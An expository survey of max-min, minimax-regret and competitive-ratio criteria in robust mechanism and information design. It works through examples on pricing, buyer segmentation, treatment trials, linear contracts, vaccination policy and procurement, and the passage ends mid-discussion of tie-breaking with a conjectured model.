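# Max-min and regret criteria in robust mechanism and information design

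## The design problem and three ways to rank designs

Mechanism design studies how to set the rules of a sale, an auction or a contract when the participants know things the designer does not. In information design, the rules are already in place and the designer chooses what each party learns before acting. Both fields originally assumed that the designer can assign a probability to everything she does not know. Their robust versions assume that she can only list what is possible, so she needs a way to rank designs without probabilities. Most of the literature uses one of three criteria. Max-min ranks a design by its worst possible payoff. Minimax regret ranks it by the largest possible gap between its payoff and the best payoff that someone who knew the facts could have achieved. The competitive ratio ranks it by the share of that best payoff it is guaranteed to reach.

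### A seller who does not know what the buyer would pay

A seller has one unit of a good and one possible buyer. The buyer's value, v, is the most he would pay, and the seller knows only that v lies between 1 and 100. If she knew v, she would charge exactly that. Asking him does not help, as Carroll (2018) points out in *Robustness in Mechanism Design and Contracting*, because a buyer who expects to pay what he says will name a low figure. So the seller commits in advance to a mechanism, which is a set of rules that determine the trade and the payment from what the buyer says or does. The simplest mechanism is a posted price. In *Information Design and Mechanism Design*, Bergemann, Heumann and Morris (2026) describe the general case as a menu, where each option pairs a payment with some quality of good or some chance of getting it.

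A menu must satisfy two constraints. The incentive constraint requires that each buyer like the option meant for him at least as much as any option meant for someone else. The participation constraint requires that he like it at least as much as not trading here, which is worth zero to him in the simplest case. Suppose the buyer's value is either 4 or 10, and the seller offers the good for certain at 7 or a one-half chance of it for 2. The buyer with value 4 would lose 3 on the first option and break even on the second, so he takes the second. The buyer with value 10 gains 3 either way, so he is willing to take the first. Both constraints hold. The seller could get the same result by tossing a coin between a price of 4 and a price of 10. The low-value buyer would then buy half the time, and the high-value buyer would always buy, at an average price of 7. With a single buyer, the seller never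 loses by considering only random posted prices (Hartline 2026, *Robustness in Mechanism Design*).

The seller might instead control what the buyer knows. An information structure is a rule that links each true value to the signals the buyer may see, and a buyer who sees a signal will pay up to his average value given that signal. Suppose the buyer has never tried the product and his value is equally likely to be 2 or 10. If a free trial shows him his value, the seller does best to charge 10, which sells half the time and earns her 5 on average. Without the trial he would pay up to 6, so she can charge 6 and sell every time, earning more than she would with the trial. Bergemann and Morris (2019), in *Information Design*, define an information designer as someone who can commit to how the parties learn about the unknown but cannot change outcomes directly. The seller can also receive information,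 and when it sorts buyers into groups that she can price separately, economists call it a segmentation.

A design is either a mechanism or an information structure, whichever the designer chooses. The state is the fact she does not know, which is the buyer's value in this example and a cost or an outside option in others. W(m, s) is the payoff of design m in state s. The ambiguity set contains all the states, or all the probability distributions over states, that she considers possible. This set can be based on very little information, as in *Robust Auction Design with Support Information* (2023), where the seller knows only a lower and an upper bound on the buyers' values.

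### Why not use a prior?

Under the standard Bayesian approach the designer holds a prior, meaning a probability π(s) for each state, and picks the design with the highest average payoff:

maxₘ Σₛ π(s) W(m, s)

If the seller thinks every value from 1 to 100 is equally likely, a price p sells with probability (100 − p)/99. Her average revenue, p(100 − p)/99, is highest at a price of 50, at about 25. The best price depends on her prior.

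The designer may have no good grounds for any particular prior. A new product, for example, has no sales history, and the little evidence available often rules out some distributions without identifying a single one. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, argues more generally that in policy research weak assumptions usually yield bounds, and exact predictions tend to rest on indefensible ones.

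A second reason is that the Bayesian optimum can depend heavily on the prior. Carroll gives the example of an auction with two buyers. With probability one half their values are independent draws between 0 and 1, and otherwise the two values are identical. The seller can collect the whole surplus by selling to the higher bidder at his own bid and making both buyers accept a side bet, in which each pays her 1 if the two bids differ and receives 1 if they match. A buyer who bids his true value breaks even on the bet on average, while one who bids anything else is sure to lose it, since a false bid will never match. But suppose the chance of identical values is really 40 per cent and the buyers know it. Each then expects to lose 0.2 on the bet and has no profit from the auction to offset the loss, so neither takes part, and the seller earns nothing because of a small error in one probability.

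### Max-min, regret and the competitive ratio

The guarantee of a design is its lowest payoff over the ambiguity set. The max-min criterion picks the design with the highest guarantee:

maxₘ minₛ W(m, s)

A design that attains this maximum is worst-case optimal, and there may be many such designs. For the seller facing values from 1 to 100, a posted price of 1 guarantees revenue of 1. Any higher price guarantees nothing, because the buyer might value the good at 1.

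The other two criteria need a benchmark. Imagine an informed planner who knows the state and chooses the best design for it, and write W*(s) for the planner's payoff, so that W*(s) = maxₘ W(m, s). Against a buyer with value v the planner charges v and earns v. The regret of a design in a state is the planner's payoff minus the design's payoff in that same state, and the minimax regret criterion picks the design whose largest regret is smallest:

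minₘ maxₛ [W*(s) − W(m, s)]

The competitive ratio of a design is the smallest fraction of the planner's payoff that it secures, and a designer who uses this criterion wants that fraction as large as possible:

maxₘ minₛ W(m, s) / W*(s)

The max-min price of 1 does badly on both measures. If the buyer's value is 100, the regret is 99 and the price earns one hundredth of what the planner would have earned.

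A smaller example shows how much the criteria can differ. Suppose the seller is deciding whether to make the good. In the bad state no buyer would pay enough to cover its cost, and in the good state one would pay a high price. She can do nothing or choose one of two designs. With design M, she takes small orders at a low price and produces only after payment. With design N, she spends 1 in advance and then sells at a high price.

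| Design | Payoff in bad state | Payoff in good state | Guarantee | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| M | 0 | 10 | 0 | 90 |
| N | −1 | 100 | −1 | 1 |
| Informed planner | 0 | 100 | | |

Max-min rejects N and ranks M equal to doing nothing, even though M is never worse than doing nothing and is better in the good state. Doing nothing is therefore a dominated design. Manski (2019), in *Econometrics for Decision Making*, calls the rule against choosing dominated actions close to universally accepted, and adds that there is no clearly best way to choose among the rest, which here means between M and N. The regret criterion selects N, which loses at most 1 relative to the planner, the amount spent in vain, while M can forgo 90 and doing nothing can forgo 100. A Bayesian would mostly agree, because N has a higher average payoff than M when the good state's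 probability exceeds 1/91, or about 1.1 per cent.

The ratio is undefined in the bad state, where the planner's payoff is zero. Hartline counts the ratio as one whenever the benchmark is zero. Under that convention, doing nothing secures none of the planner's payoff and M secures a tenth. The convention makes little sense for N because it would hide the loss of 1, and no positive fraction of zero is as low as −1. The ratio suits problems like pricing a good already in stock, where payoffs cannot be negative and zero has an obvious meaning, such as "no sale".

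Max-min ranks designs only by their lowest payoff, regardless of how they perform in other states. Regret compares a design's payoff with the planner's in every state and depends only on the gap. A disaster that would cost the seller 1,000 under every design therefore adds nothing to the regret of any of them. The ratio depends on proportions rather than absolute size, so losing half of 2 counts the same as losing half of 200. None of the three criteria depends on how likely a state is.

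Hartline works through the case of a single buyer. The worst case for max-min is the lowest value, where there is little to gain, while regret depends on the high values, where there is most to lose. The ratio criterion protects equally against every value by using a lottery over prices. With values from 1 to 100, let ρ = 1/(1 + ln 100), which is about 0.18. The seller charges 1 with probability ρ and spreads the remaining probability over higher prices p with density ρ/p. For a buyer with value v, expected revenue is ρ from the price of 1, plus the integral from 1 to v of p × (ρ/p), which is ρ(v − 1). The total is ρv, or about 18 per cent of the planner's revenue whatever v is. In money, though, the lottery guarantees only about 0.18, whereas a fixed price of 1 guarantees 1.

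### The game against Nature

All three problems are zero-sum games between the designer and an imagined opponent, usually called Nature. The designer commits to a design, then Nature sees it and picks the worst state for it. The criteria differ only in how they score the outcome. Nature minimizes the payoff under max-min, maximizes the regret under minimax regret, and minimizes the fraction under the competitive ratio.

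Imagining Nature as an opponent gives a short way to prove that a design is optimal. A saddle point is a design m₀ and a worst-case distribution π₀ over states, each the best reply to the other. Under max-min, let V be the average payoff when m₀ meets π₀. Since π₀ is the worst that Nature can do to m₀, the design earns at least V in every state. Since m₀ is the best reply to π₀, every other design averages at most V against π₀, and so must earn V or less in some state. No other design can therefore have a higher guarantee. For the seller with values from 1 to 100, the saddle point is a price of 1 and a buyer whose value is certainly 1. The price earns 1 from every buyer, and no mechanism can earn more than 1 from a buyer whose value is 1.

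Under the regret criterion, both the designer and Nature usually randomise at the saddle point. In the table's example, suppose the seller chooses N with probability 90/91 and M with probability 1/91. Her average regret is 90/91 in the bad state, where only N causes regret, and 90 × 1/91 = 90/91 in the good state, where only M does. Now suppose Nature chooses the bad state with probability 90/91. Against that distribution, M and N each have an average regret of 90/91 and doing nothing has 100/91, so no mixture of the three can guarantee less than 90/91. The seller's lottery is therefore optimal. Its largest average regret is about 0.01 lower than the largest regret of N alone, which is 1.

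A saddle point need not exist when the choices are unlimited. Wald (1950), in *Statistical Decision Functions*, gives the example of a game in which two players each name a whole number and the higher number wins, so either player can always do better by going higher than the other. Von Neumann had proved that a solution always exists with finitely many choices and randomisation. A saddle-point proof does not require anyone to believe the worst-case distribution. Wald conceded that one can hardly say that Nature wants to do harm, and argued only that, since its choice is unknown, it is "perhaps not unreasonable" to act as if it did.

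### Where the criteria came from

The statistician Abraham Wald studied how to choose a procedure for drawing conclusions from data. According to Giocoli's *From Wald to Savage* (2011), he first proposed minimising the largest expected loss in 1939, and in 1945 he recast the problem as a game against Nature. His 1950 book set out the full theory and defended the rule as reasonable when no prior exists or the experimenter does not know it. If loss is read as negative payoff, this rule is max-min. Leonard Savage's review of the book, *The Theory of Statistical Decision* (1951), instead measured loss as regret, the shortfall from the best attainable payoff in the same state. Savage disliked the word "regret", which he thought "charged with emotion", and in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1972), a revision of his 1954 book, he gave Wald much of the credit for the idea. Savage called Wald's original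 rule "utterly untenable for statistics" because it can recommend the same action whatever the evidence turns out to be. The ratio reached contract theory later. Carroll's earliest example is a 1978 model by Hurwicz and Shapiro of a worker whose cost of effort the employer does not know, and computer scientists brought the ratio into auction design around 2001.

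## When the worst case leaves nothing to guarantee

Solving a max-min problem can take a long time and still not help the designer choose. The designer can often see this in advance from the informed planner's payoff, W*(s), alone.

### A bound to compute first

No design beats the planner in any state, so W(m, s) ≤ W*(s) for every design m and every state s. The lowest payoff of m over the states is therefore at most the planner's lowest payoff. Since this holds for every design, it holds for the one with the highest guarantee:

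maxₘ minₛ W(m, s) ≤ minₛ W*(s)

Suppose that doing nothing pays 0 in every state, and that in some possible state the designer cannot gain anything whatever she does. Then no design can guarantee more than 0. Doing nothing guarantees exactly 0, so it is worst-case optimal, as is every other design that never makes a loss. The highest guarantee is called trivial when it is no better than that of doing nothing. Before working on any mechanism, the designer should check whether her ambiguity set contains a state in which she could gain nothing even if she knew the state. If the set contains probability distributions, one that puts all its weight on such a state has the same effect.

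The bound is an upper limit, so a positive bound does not ensure a positive guarantee. Suppose a manufacturer must commit to one of two plug standards before learning which one the market will adopt. The right choice earns 10 and the wrong one loses 10. A planner who knows the state earns 10 in both states, so the bound is 10. But choosing either standard risks a loss of 10, a fair coin toss between them averages 0 in both states, and any other odds average less than 0 in one of them. The manufacturer's highest guarantee is therefore 0, the same as staying out of the market.

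### An unknown outside option

*Robust Price Discrimination* (Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues, 2024) considers a market designer who wants to help buyers and knows what they would pay, but does not know the seller's outside option. The paper's example is a purchasing group that can credibly share information about how much its members value a product, but does not know what an arriving seller could get for the goods elsewhere. The group chooses how to segment the buyers. The seller, whose outside option is worth s per unit, then sets the most profitable price for each segment, choosing the lowest if several are equally profitable.

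If s may be higher than every member's value, the seller may prefer to sell elsewhere whatever the group tells her. In that case there is no trade, and the buyers get 0 under every segmentation. Arieli and colleagues conclude that the max-min approach is "not very insightful" here, so they minimise regret instead.

An example shows what is lost. Suppose the group has 90 members, of whom 30 value the product at 4, 30 at 8 and 30 at 12. A seller with s = 0 and no information charges 8 and earns 480 from 60 sales, and the members gain 120 in total. The group can do better by sorting its members into two segments. Segment A contains all 30 members with value 4, 10 with value 8 and 20 with value 12. Prices of 4, 8 and 12 all earn the seller 240 in this segment, so she charges 4. Segment B contains everyone else, and she charges them 8. The members now gain 240 in total, 200 in A and 40 in B.

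No segmentation can give them more than 240. The total gains from trade are 720, and the seller can always secure 480 by ignoring the information. In 2015 Bergemann, Brooks and Morris proved that when the designer knows s, some segmentation always gives the buyers everything above the seller's no-information profit. So the planner's payoff is

W*(s) = total gains from trade at s − the seller's profit at s without information

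But the group does not know s. If s is 1, the seller earns 220 in segment A by charging 12, compared with 210 by charging 8 and 180 by charging 4. She therefore charges 12, and the members of A gain nothing. The table shows the members' total gain for several values of s.

| Segmentation | s = 0 | s = 1 | s = 6 | s = 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segments A and B | 240 | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| No information | 120 | 120 | 0 | 0 |
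| Seller learns every member's value | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Informed planner | 240 | 210 | 60 | 0 |

The better choice between the first two rows depends on s, because sorting the members doubles their gain when s is 0 and cuts it by two thirds when s is 1. Max-min ranks the two equally because both have a guarantee of 0. It gives the same rank to telling the seller every member's value, a dominated design that leaves the members with nothing in every state.

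Arieli and colleagues prove that the guarantee W*(s) is already 0 once s reaches the second-highest value, which is 8 in this example. If s is between 8 and 12, the seller can gain only by selling to the thirty members with value 12. She can charge them 12 without any information, so she takes all the gains.

Max-min can rank the segmentations if we assume that s is at most some cap below 8, which leaves out the states in which no segmentation helps the members, but the cap then determines which segmentation it selects. A seller with a better outside option never charges less, so the members' gain from any given segmentation falls or stays the same as s rises. The worst state is therefore always the cap, and max-min selects a segmentation that would be best if s were certain to equal the cap. For caps between 4 and 8 the highest guarantee is 30 × (8 − cap), which is 60 for a cap of 6 and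 3 for a cap of 7.9. The 60 can be guaranteed, for example, by putting fifteen of the members with value 12 in a segment with all thirty of those with value 8, and keeping the members with value 4 apart. This segmentation also gives the members 60 when s is 0, although another would give them 240.

### Three symptoms of an uninformative guarantee

In the purchasing group's problem, every segmentation has the same guarantee, zero. A seller with a good in stock who knows only that the buyer's value lies between 0 and 1 faces the same kind of tie. A buyer with value 0 pays nothing at any price, so prices of 0.01, 0.5 and 1 all guarantee 0.

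Having several goods to sell does not solve this problem. Zhang (2021), in *Auctioning Multiple Goods without Priors*, studies a designer who sells several goods to several bidders and knows only an upper limit on each bidder's value for each good. One example is a sale of newly listed shares to institutions whose budgets are roughly public but whose opinions of the shares are not. Zhang observes that keeping all the goods is optimal under max-min, because every bidder may value every good at zero, in which case the designer would earn nothing even with complete information. But the goods cost nothing to supply in Zhang's model, so every auction that never pays money out is also optimal. In one of Zhang's cases, three bidders each value a different one of three goods at 1 and the other two at 0. Selling the goods as one bundle earns at most 1, while separate auctions with a minimum price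 of 0.9 would earn 2.7, but max-min ranks the two equally.

Another example is trade between a seller and a buyer with private values. A broker who knows neither value sets the rules and wants to maximise the gains from trade. If the buyer may value the good less than the seller does, no rule can guarantee a gain. Forbidding trade is therefore worst-case optimal, and so is letting them trade at a fixed price of 50, or of 90, whenever both agree. Max-min does exclude rules that can cause a loss. If the broker paid a subsidy of 5 on each trade, for example, the good could pass to a buyer who valued it at 5 less than the seller did, so the guarantee would be −5.

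Papers seldom state ties at zero as theorems. Arieli and colleagues and Zhang both discuss them in a few sentences of their introductions, as a reason to change the criterion. Readers can check a max-min result for a tie by comparing the guarantee with the payoff from doing nothing.

Max-min can also pick a single design that suits only the least promising state. For example, it sets a price of 1 for a buyer whose value lies between 1 and 100. More generally, when the value ranges from *a* to *b*, with *a* above 0, a posted price of *a* is the only worst-case optimal mechanism. To earn *a* from a buyer with value *a*, the seller must sell to him for certain at that price. Every other buyer can then take the same option, so nobody pays more. *Robust Selling Mechanisms* (Carrasco, Farinha Luz and colleagues, 2015) calls this solution trivial and credits Bergemann and Schlag with the same observation.

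The upper limit b has no effect on the price, so a seller should charge the same whether her buyer might pay up to 100 or up to a million. Exactly one price is optimal when the lower limit a is positive, however small, but every price is optimal when a is 0. If the value lies between 1 and 100 and the seller must spend 2 to make the good before she meets the buyer, her only worst-case optimal choice is not to make it.

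When a published theorem gives an extreme prescription, the optimal design depends on one end of the ambiguity set, and the worst-case distribution puts all its weight on one state. The bound then holds with equality. More generally, if the planner's best design for the worst state earns at least as much in every other state as in the worst one, that design is worst-case optimal, and the rest of the ambiguity set does not affect the choice.

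The last symptom is that many designs share the same positive guarantee. Carrasco and colleagues assume the seller also knows the average value of each good. Suppose values lie between 0 and 1 and average 0.5. The buyer can no longer be certain to value the good at 0, so the guarantee is positive. With one good, the seller gets the highest guarantee, about 0.19, by drawing her price at random from a particular distribution. Her expected revenue is 0 from a buyer with a value below about 0.19, and above that it rises in a straight line to about 0.48 from a buyer with value 1.

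With two such goods, the seller can draw a separate price for each or one price for the pair. Carrasco and colleagues prove that separate sale and full bundling both attain the highest guarantee, which is about 0.37 in this example. From a buyer who values one good at 1 and the other at 0, separate prices earn about 0.48 on average. The bundle earns about 0.37 from him, because it is worth 1 to him, just as it is to a buyer who values each good at 0.5. As a buyer's value for a single good increases, revenue from that good is flat at first and then rises in a straight line, so an uneven split of the same total value never lowers the revenue from separate prices. Separate sale therefore earns at least as much as the bundle from every buyer and more from some, which makes bundling a dominated design even though it is worst-case optimal.

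A theorem of this kind gives a positive guarantee for an optimal mechanism but does not prove that no other mechanism is optimal. Although the guarantee is correct, it is not a reason to prefer that mechanism over others with the same guarantee. This difficulty also arises in procurement.

### When max-min ignores the evidence

In Wald's statistical problems, a design is a rule that assigns an action to each possible set of data, and its payoff in a state is its average payoff over the data that state might produce. Savage, who called the max-min criterion "ultrapessimistic", objected that it can select a rule that ignores the data, however extensive they are. Manski notes in *Econometrics for Decision Making* that Savage did not develop the objection. In *Statistical Treatment Rules for Heterogeneous Populations*, Manski (2004) proved that this can happen in a choice between a standard treatment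 whose average result is known and a new one whose average result is unknown.

Suppose the standard treatment cures 50 per cent of patients, and the new one cures either 40 or 90 per cent. A health planner tests the new treatment on 100 patients and considers adopting it if more than half of them recover. If its true cure rate is 90 per cent, the trial will almost certainly lead her to adopt it. If the true rate is 40 per cent, the chance of more than 50 recoveries is about 1.7 per cent. Per 1,000 future patients, the two rules produce these average numbers of cures:

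| Rule | New treatment cures 40% | New treatment cures 90% | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always use the standard treatment | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Follow the trial | 498.3 | 900 | 498.3 |

Max-min selects the first rule, giving up 400 cures in one state to avoid losing fewer than two in the other. An informed planner would use the standard treatment in the bad state and cure 500, so no rule can guarantee more than 500, and any rule that sometimes adopts the new treatment in that state guarantees less. A larger trial reduces the chance of error but never to zero, so max-min still selects the first rule. Even a rule that adopts the new treatment only if all 100 trial patients recover guarantees fewer than 500 cures, although the chance that they all recover in the bad state is about 1 in 10⁴⁰.

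A trial that revealed the true cure rate without error would have no value to this planner either, because her guarantee would be 500 with or without it. In general, the most a max-min designer would pay to learn the state is the gap between the two sides of the bound, and here there is no gap. By the same reasoning, the purchasing group would pay nothing to learn the seller's outside option, even though knowing that s was 1 would let it raise its members' gain from 40 to 210. Sadler (2015), in *Minimax and the value of information*, confirms that in some problems no experiment has any value under max-min, and defends regret against the criticism that it has the same flaw.

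Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2023), in *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification*, extend the result to cases where even unlimited data would not settle which option is better. In one of their examples, a policy maker has estimates of a policy's effect in several countries and must decide whether to introduce it in another. Under max-min she never introduces it, whatever the estimates. Their proof uses the same upper bound and requires that the status quo's lowest payoff over all states equal its lowest payoff over the states in which it is the better choice.

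*Statistical Decision Theory Respecting Stochastic Dominance* (2023) claims, without this condition, that always using one treatment is the only max-min solution whenever its worst case is better than the other's and the data can mislead. That is not true in general. Suppose that in one state the old treatment cures 90 per cent of patients and the new one 40, while in the other the old one cures 50 per cent and the new one 95. The old treatment has the better worst case, 50 per cent against 40. But a rule that uses trial data and picks the better treatment 95 per cent of the time cures 87.5 per cent on average in the first state and about 93 per cent in the second, so it is better under max-min. The condition fails here because the old treatment does worst in a state where the new one is better. A planner who knew the state could cure at least 90 per cent, well above the 50 per cent that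 the old treatment guarantees, which leaves room for the data to help.

When neither treatment's effect is known, the max-min criterion can produce a tie instead of a bias towards the status quo. Montiel Olea and colleagues note that if both options can be arbitrarily bad, every rule is typically worst-case optimal. Manski (2026), in *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions*, describes an early Covid-19 trial in which 19 of the 99 patients given the drug pair lopinavir–ritonavir died within 28 days, against 25 of the 100 who received only standard care. The investigators reported no benefit because the difference was not statistically significant, but Manski thinks a clinician could reasonably have seen it as suggestive. A max-min clinician who put no limits on either death rate would have been indifferent between the treatments whatever the trial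 found, because every patient might die under either one.

Evidence affects max-min if it removes states from the ambiguity set. If 90 of the 100 patients in the health planner's trial recovered, she might decide that a cure rate of 40 per cent was no longer credible, drop that state, and adopt the new treatment. But a rate of 40 per cent could still have produced 90 recoveries, and max-min gives her no rule for how improbable the results must be under a state before she drops it. Another option, which *Statistical Decision Theory Respecting Stochastic Dominance* also examines, is to judge each rule by a low percentile of its results across possible trials instead of by the average. At the 5th percentile, a 1.7 per cent chance of error no longer counts against following the trial. In this example, though, the two rules then tie, because both guarantee 500 cures.

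## Repairing max-min with more knowledge or a second criterion

A designer whose highest guarantee is trivial can keep the max-min criterion and repair it in one of two ways. She can use more knowledge to rule out the states in which she gains nothing, which shrinks the ambiguity set and raises the guarantee. Or she can leave the set unchanged and use a second criterion to choose among the designs that tie for the highest guarantee.

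### A known average value

A seller who knows that the buyer's value lies between 0 and 1 can guarantee herself positive expected revenue if she also knows the average value, k. Carrasco and colleagues show that the highest guarantee, r, solves r(1 − ln r) = k, so r is about 0.187 when k is 1/2. She achieves it by drawing a random price p between r and 1, with density proportional to 1/p. For k = 1/2 the density is 1/(1.678p), because ln(1/r) is 1.678.

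A buyer with value v above r accepts every price up to v, so his average payment is the integral from r to v of p × 1/(1.678p), which is (v − r)/1.678. A buyer with value below r pays nothing, and the formula is negative there. Revenue is therefore at least (v − r)/1.678 at every value. This bound is linear in v, so its average depends only on the mean, and expected revenue is at least (0.5 − 0.187)/1.678, or 0.187, whatever the distribution of values around that mean.

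No mechanism guarantees more than r. Suppose the chance that the buyer's value is at least p equals r/p for every p from r to 1, which leaves a chance r that his value is exactly 1. This distribution has mean k. Every price p from r to 1 earns p × r/p = r against it, and lower prices earn less. The random price and this distribution form a saddle point.

Randomising the price helps a great deal here. The best fixed price, about 0.29, guarantees only 0.086, because Nature can put many buyers' values just below any price it sees.

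Knowing the mean prevents Nature from making every buyer's value 0, but the seller also needs an upper limit on values. Without one, Nature could reach the required mean by giving a tiny share of buyers an enormous value and everyone else almost none. With the mean still at 0.5, raising the upper limit from 1 to 10 cuts the guarantee to about 0.087, and raising it to 100 cuts it to about 0.059. An error in the mean lowers the guarantee by a limited amount. If the true mean is 0.4, the random price designed for a mean of 0.5 and an upper limit of 1 still earns at least 0.127.

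Carrasco and colleagues suggest that a seller might estimate the mean by regression from a sample too small to reveal the whole distribution. They credit Carroll with another interpretation, in which the buyer initially expects the good to be worth k to him and may learn more before he buys, so his later valuations must average k whatever he might learn. Bergemann and Schlag (2011) instead assume that the seller has an estimated distribution and considers only distributions close to it. She posts a single price, which falls as she allows for larger errors in the estimate.

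### Carroll's linear contract

In 2015 Carroll studied an employer who knows only some of the actions open to a worker. He proved that a linear contract, which pays the worker a fixed share of output, is worst-case optimal. Suppose the employer knows one action that produces 100 and costs the worker 25 in effort. The worker may have any number of other actions, and the employer cannot make him pay her.

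If his share is a, the known action gives the worker 100a − 25. He takes another action only if it gives him at least as much. Since effort never costs less than zero, its output must then be at least 100 − 25/a. The employer keeps the fraction 1 − a of output, so she gets at least

(1 − a)(100 − 25/a) = 125 − 25/a − 100a

This is largest at a = 1/2, where it equals (√100 − √25)² = 25. In the worst case, the worker also has an action that produces 50 with no effort. He earns 25 from either action, and the employer gets 25 instead of the 50 she would have kept from the known action.

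The guarantee depends on the employer knowing of one profitable action. If she knew of none, the worker might have nothing productive to do, and no contract could guarantee her anything. Unknown actions do limited harm because the worker switches only to an action that pays him at least as well, and under a share contract she earns money whenever he does.

Two contracts can tie even when their guarantee is positive. Suppose the employer instead pays a flat bonus of 50 whenever output reaches 100. The known action still gives the worker 25, so he switches only to actions that earn the bonus at least half the time. She keeps at least 50 each time they do, so the bonus also guarantees her 25. Which contract is better depends on what other actions the worker has. If he can also produce 90 without effort, the employer gets 45 under the share and 50 under the bonus. If he can instead produce 400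 at a cost of 100, she gets 200 under the share and 50 under the bonus.

### An outside option with a known mean

Kun Zhang (2025), in *Uncharted Waters*, studies a seller who does not know what else her buyer could get. Her new product is worth 1 to the buyer with probability μ and 0 otherwise, and at first neither side knows which. The seller sets a price p and decides how much the buyer learns about the product, for example through the length of a free trial. The buyer can pay a search cost s to discover the value of his best alternative, which lies between 0 and 1. The seller knows the mean ξ of that value but not its distribution.

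If the search cost s is high enough, the seller does best to let the buyer find out exactly whether the product suits him. A buyer whom it suits gains 1 − p by buying at once. Searching is most attractive to him when the alternative is worth 1 with probability ξ and 0 otherwise. Searching would then gain him an extra p with probability ξ, so he buys without searching if ξp is at most s. A price of s/ξ therefore keeps all such buyers and guarantees the seller μs/ξ. With μ and ξ both 1/2 and a search cost of 0.2, the price is 0.4 and the guarantee is 0.2. If the seller did not know the alternative's average value, it might be worth 1 for certain, so she could charge no more than 0.2 and her guarantee would fall to 0.1.

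When searching is free, the seller's best policy is to give buyers noisy information. With μ and ξ still at 1/2, she charges about 0.27. About a fifth of buyers learn that the product does not suit them, and the others' estimates of its value are spread evenly between 0.27 and 1. The chance of a sale then falls linearly as the alternative improves, until it reaches zero. As with the random price, Nature gains nothing by rearranging values around the same mean. The guarantee is about 0.067, and it would be 0 if she did not know the mean.

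Zhang points out that a range for the mean works just as well, since Nature would always choose the top of the range. The seller's protection therefore comes from an upper limit on how good the alternatives are on average. Buyers can unexpectedly face a higher price when the search cost falls. In this example, once it drops below 0.1, the seller stops trying to prevent searches and raises her price from 0.20 to 0.33.

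### Known values, unknown information

In an auction, revenue also depends on what the bidders know about their own values and about one another's. Brooks and Du (2024), in *On the Structure of Informationally Robust Optimal Mechanisms*, assume that the designer knows the distribution of values but not what the participants know or which equilibrium they will play. Their ambiguity set contains every information structure, and they assume that participants play the equilibrium that is worst for the designer. They require every participant to have a safe action, such as bidding zero in an auction, that never leaves him worse off than staying out.

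With one buyer, missing information can lower the seller's guaranteed revenue. Suppose the good is equally likely to be worth 0 or 1 to him. If he knows which, the seller can charge 1 and sell half the time. If he knows nothing, she can charge 0.5 and always sell. She earns 0.5 on average in both cases, so the difficult cases are those in which he is partly informed. He will pay up to his estimate of the chance that the good is worth 1. That estimate lies between 0 and 1 and averages 1/2, and every such distribution of estimates can arise from some information structure. The seller therefore faces the same problem as one who knows only that the average value is 1/2, and her guarantee is again 0.187.

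To prove that a mechanism is optimal, Brooks and Du define the potential of an information structure as the highest payoff any mechanism could achieve under it. If a mechanism's guarantee equals the potential of some information structure, the mechanism is optimal, as at a saddle point. For revenue-maximising auctions, including those of several goods, they prove that the highest guarantee equals the lowest potential.

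In *Informational Robustness in Mechanism Design* (2025), Brooks and Du fix the values and leave the information open because a designer may know fairly well what the goods are worth, but an information structure is only a rough model of what people know. A mechanism that depends on the details of that model can fail when they change, as the side bet on matching values did. They expect the most difficult information structures to lead to mechanisms that are simple and keep working in other settings.

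### How the assumed knowledge changes the answer

In all four cases the guarantee holds only if the added knowledge is correct, and different knowledge can lead to a different kind of policy. *Prices vs. Quantities* (Kang, 2026) considers a regulator of a good, such as vaccination, that also benefits people other than the recipient. The regulator knows how much people would pay and the average benefit to others, but not whether the people who would pay most are the ones whose vaccination helps others most.

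Suppose a dose costs 30, and a third of the population is willing to pay 40, a third 10 and a third 1. Each vaccination benefits others by 25 on average. The regulator can do nothing, cut the price to 5 with a subsidy of 25, or require everyone to be vaccinated. The table gives the guaranteed total surplus per person.

| Policy | Who gets vaccinated | Guarantee, pattern of benefits unknown | Guarantee, if keener people help others at least as much |
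|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | Those who would pay 40 | 3.3 | 11.7 |
| Subsidy of 25 | Those who would pay 40 or 10 | −3.3 | 13.3 |
| Mandate | Everyone | 12 | 12 |

If the regulator knows nothing about the pattern, all the benefit to others might come from the people who stay unvaccinated, and only the mandate is safe from this. If she knows that vaccinating keener people helps others at least as much, the worst case is that everyone's vaccination has the same benefit, and the subsidy is best. Kang proves that these results hold generally. When the regulator knows only the average benefit, the best possible pricing scheme amounts to a minimum quantity. When she also knows that benefits rise with willingness to pay, a uniform subsidy equal to the average benefit is optimal. A regulator who wrongly assumes that benefits rise with willingness to pay could end up with −3.3.

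### Ties in procurement

The other repair adds a second criterion and leaves the knowledge used in the max-min step unchanged. A procurement example shows why a designer might need it. A buyer purchases a quantity q from a single seller. The buyer's marginal value at quantity q is 1 − q, so the total value is q − q²/2. The seller's cost per unit, c, lies between 0 and 1/2, and only he knows it. The buyer commits in advance to a schedule that sets a quantity and a payment for each cost the seller might report.

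A seller with a low cost can claim a higher one, so the buyer has to leave him a profit, called a rent. If she buys q(x) from a seller with cost x, the smallest rent that makes a seller with cost c honest is the integral of q(x) from c to 1/2. Her payoff is the value of the goods minus their cost and the rent.

If the buyer knew that the cost was 1/2, she would do best to buy 1/2 of a unit, which is worth 3/8 and costs 1/4. Her guarantee therefore cannot exceed 1/8. She can attain it by buying 1/2 from every seller for a payment of 1/4, or by buying the efficient quantity 1 − c, at which marginal value equals cost. Under the efficient schedule, low-cost sellers keep all the extra gains from trade as rent, so she earns exactly 1/8 at every cost. A third schedule, which buys 3/4 − c/2, earns her 1/8 + (1/2 − c)²/8. This is 1/8 when the cost is 1/2 and more at every lower cost, rising to 5/32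 at zero cost. The third schedule therefore dominates the first two, although all three are worst-case optimal.

Mishra, Patil and Pavan (2026) show in *Robust Procurement Design* that a schedule is worst-case optimal if and only if the highest-cost seller earns no rent and the buyer's payoff at every cost, calculated for the lowest possible demand, is at least the highest payoff any schedule can guarantee. Infinitely many schedules meet these conditions and so tie under the max-min criterion.

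### Choosing with a conjectured model

Mishra and colleagues break the tie among worst-case optimal designs with a conjectured model, the designer's best estimate of demand and the distribution of costs. Of these designs, the designer chooses the one with the highest average payoff under the conjectured model.

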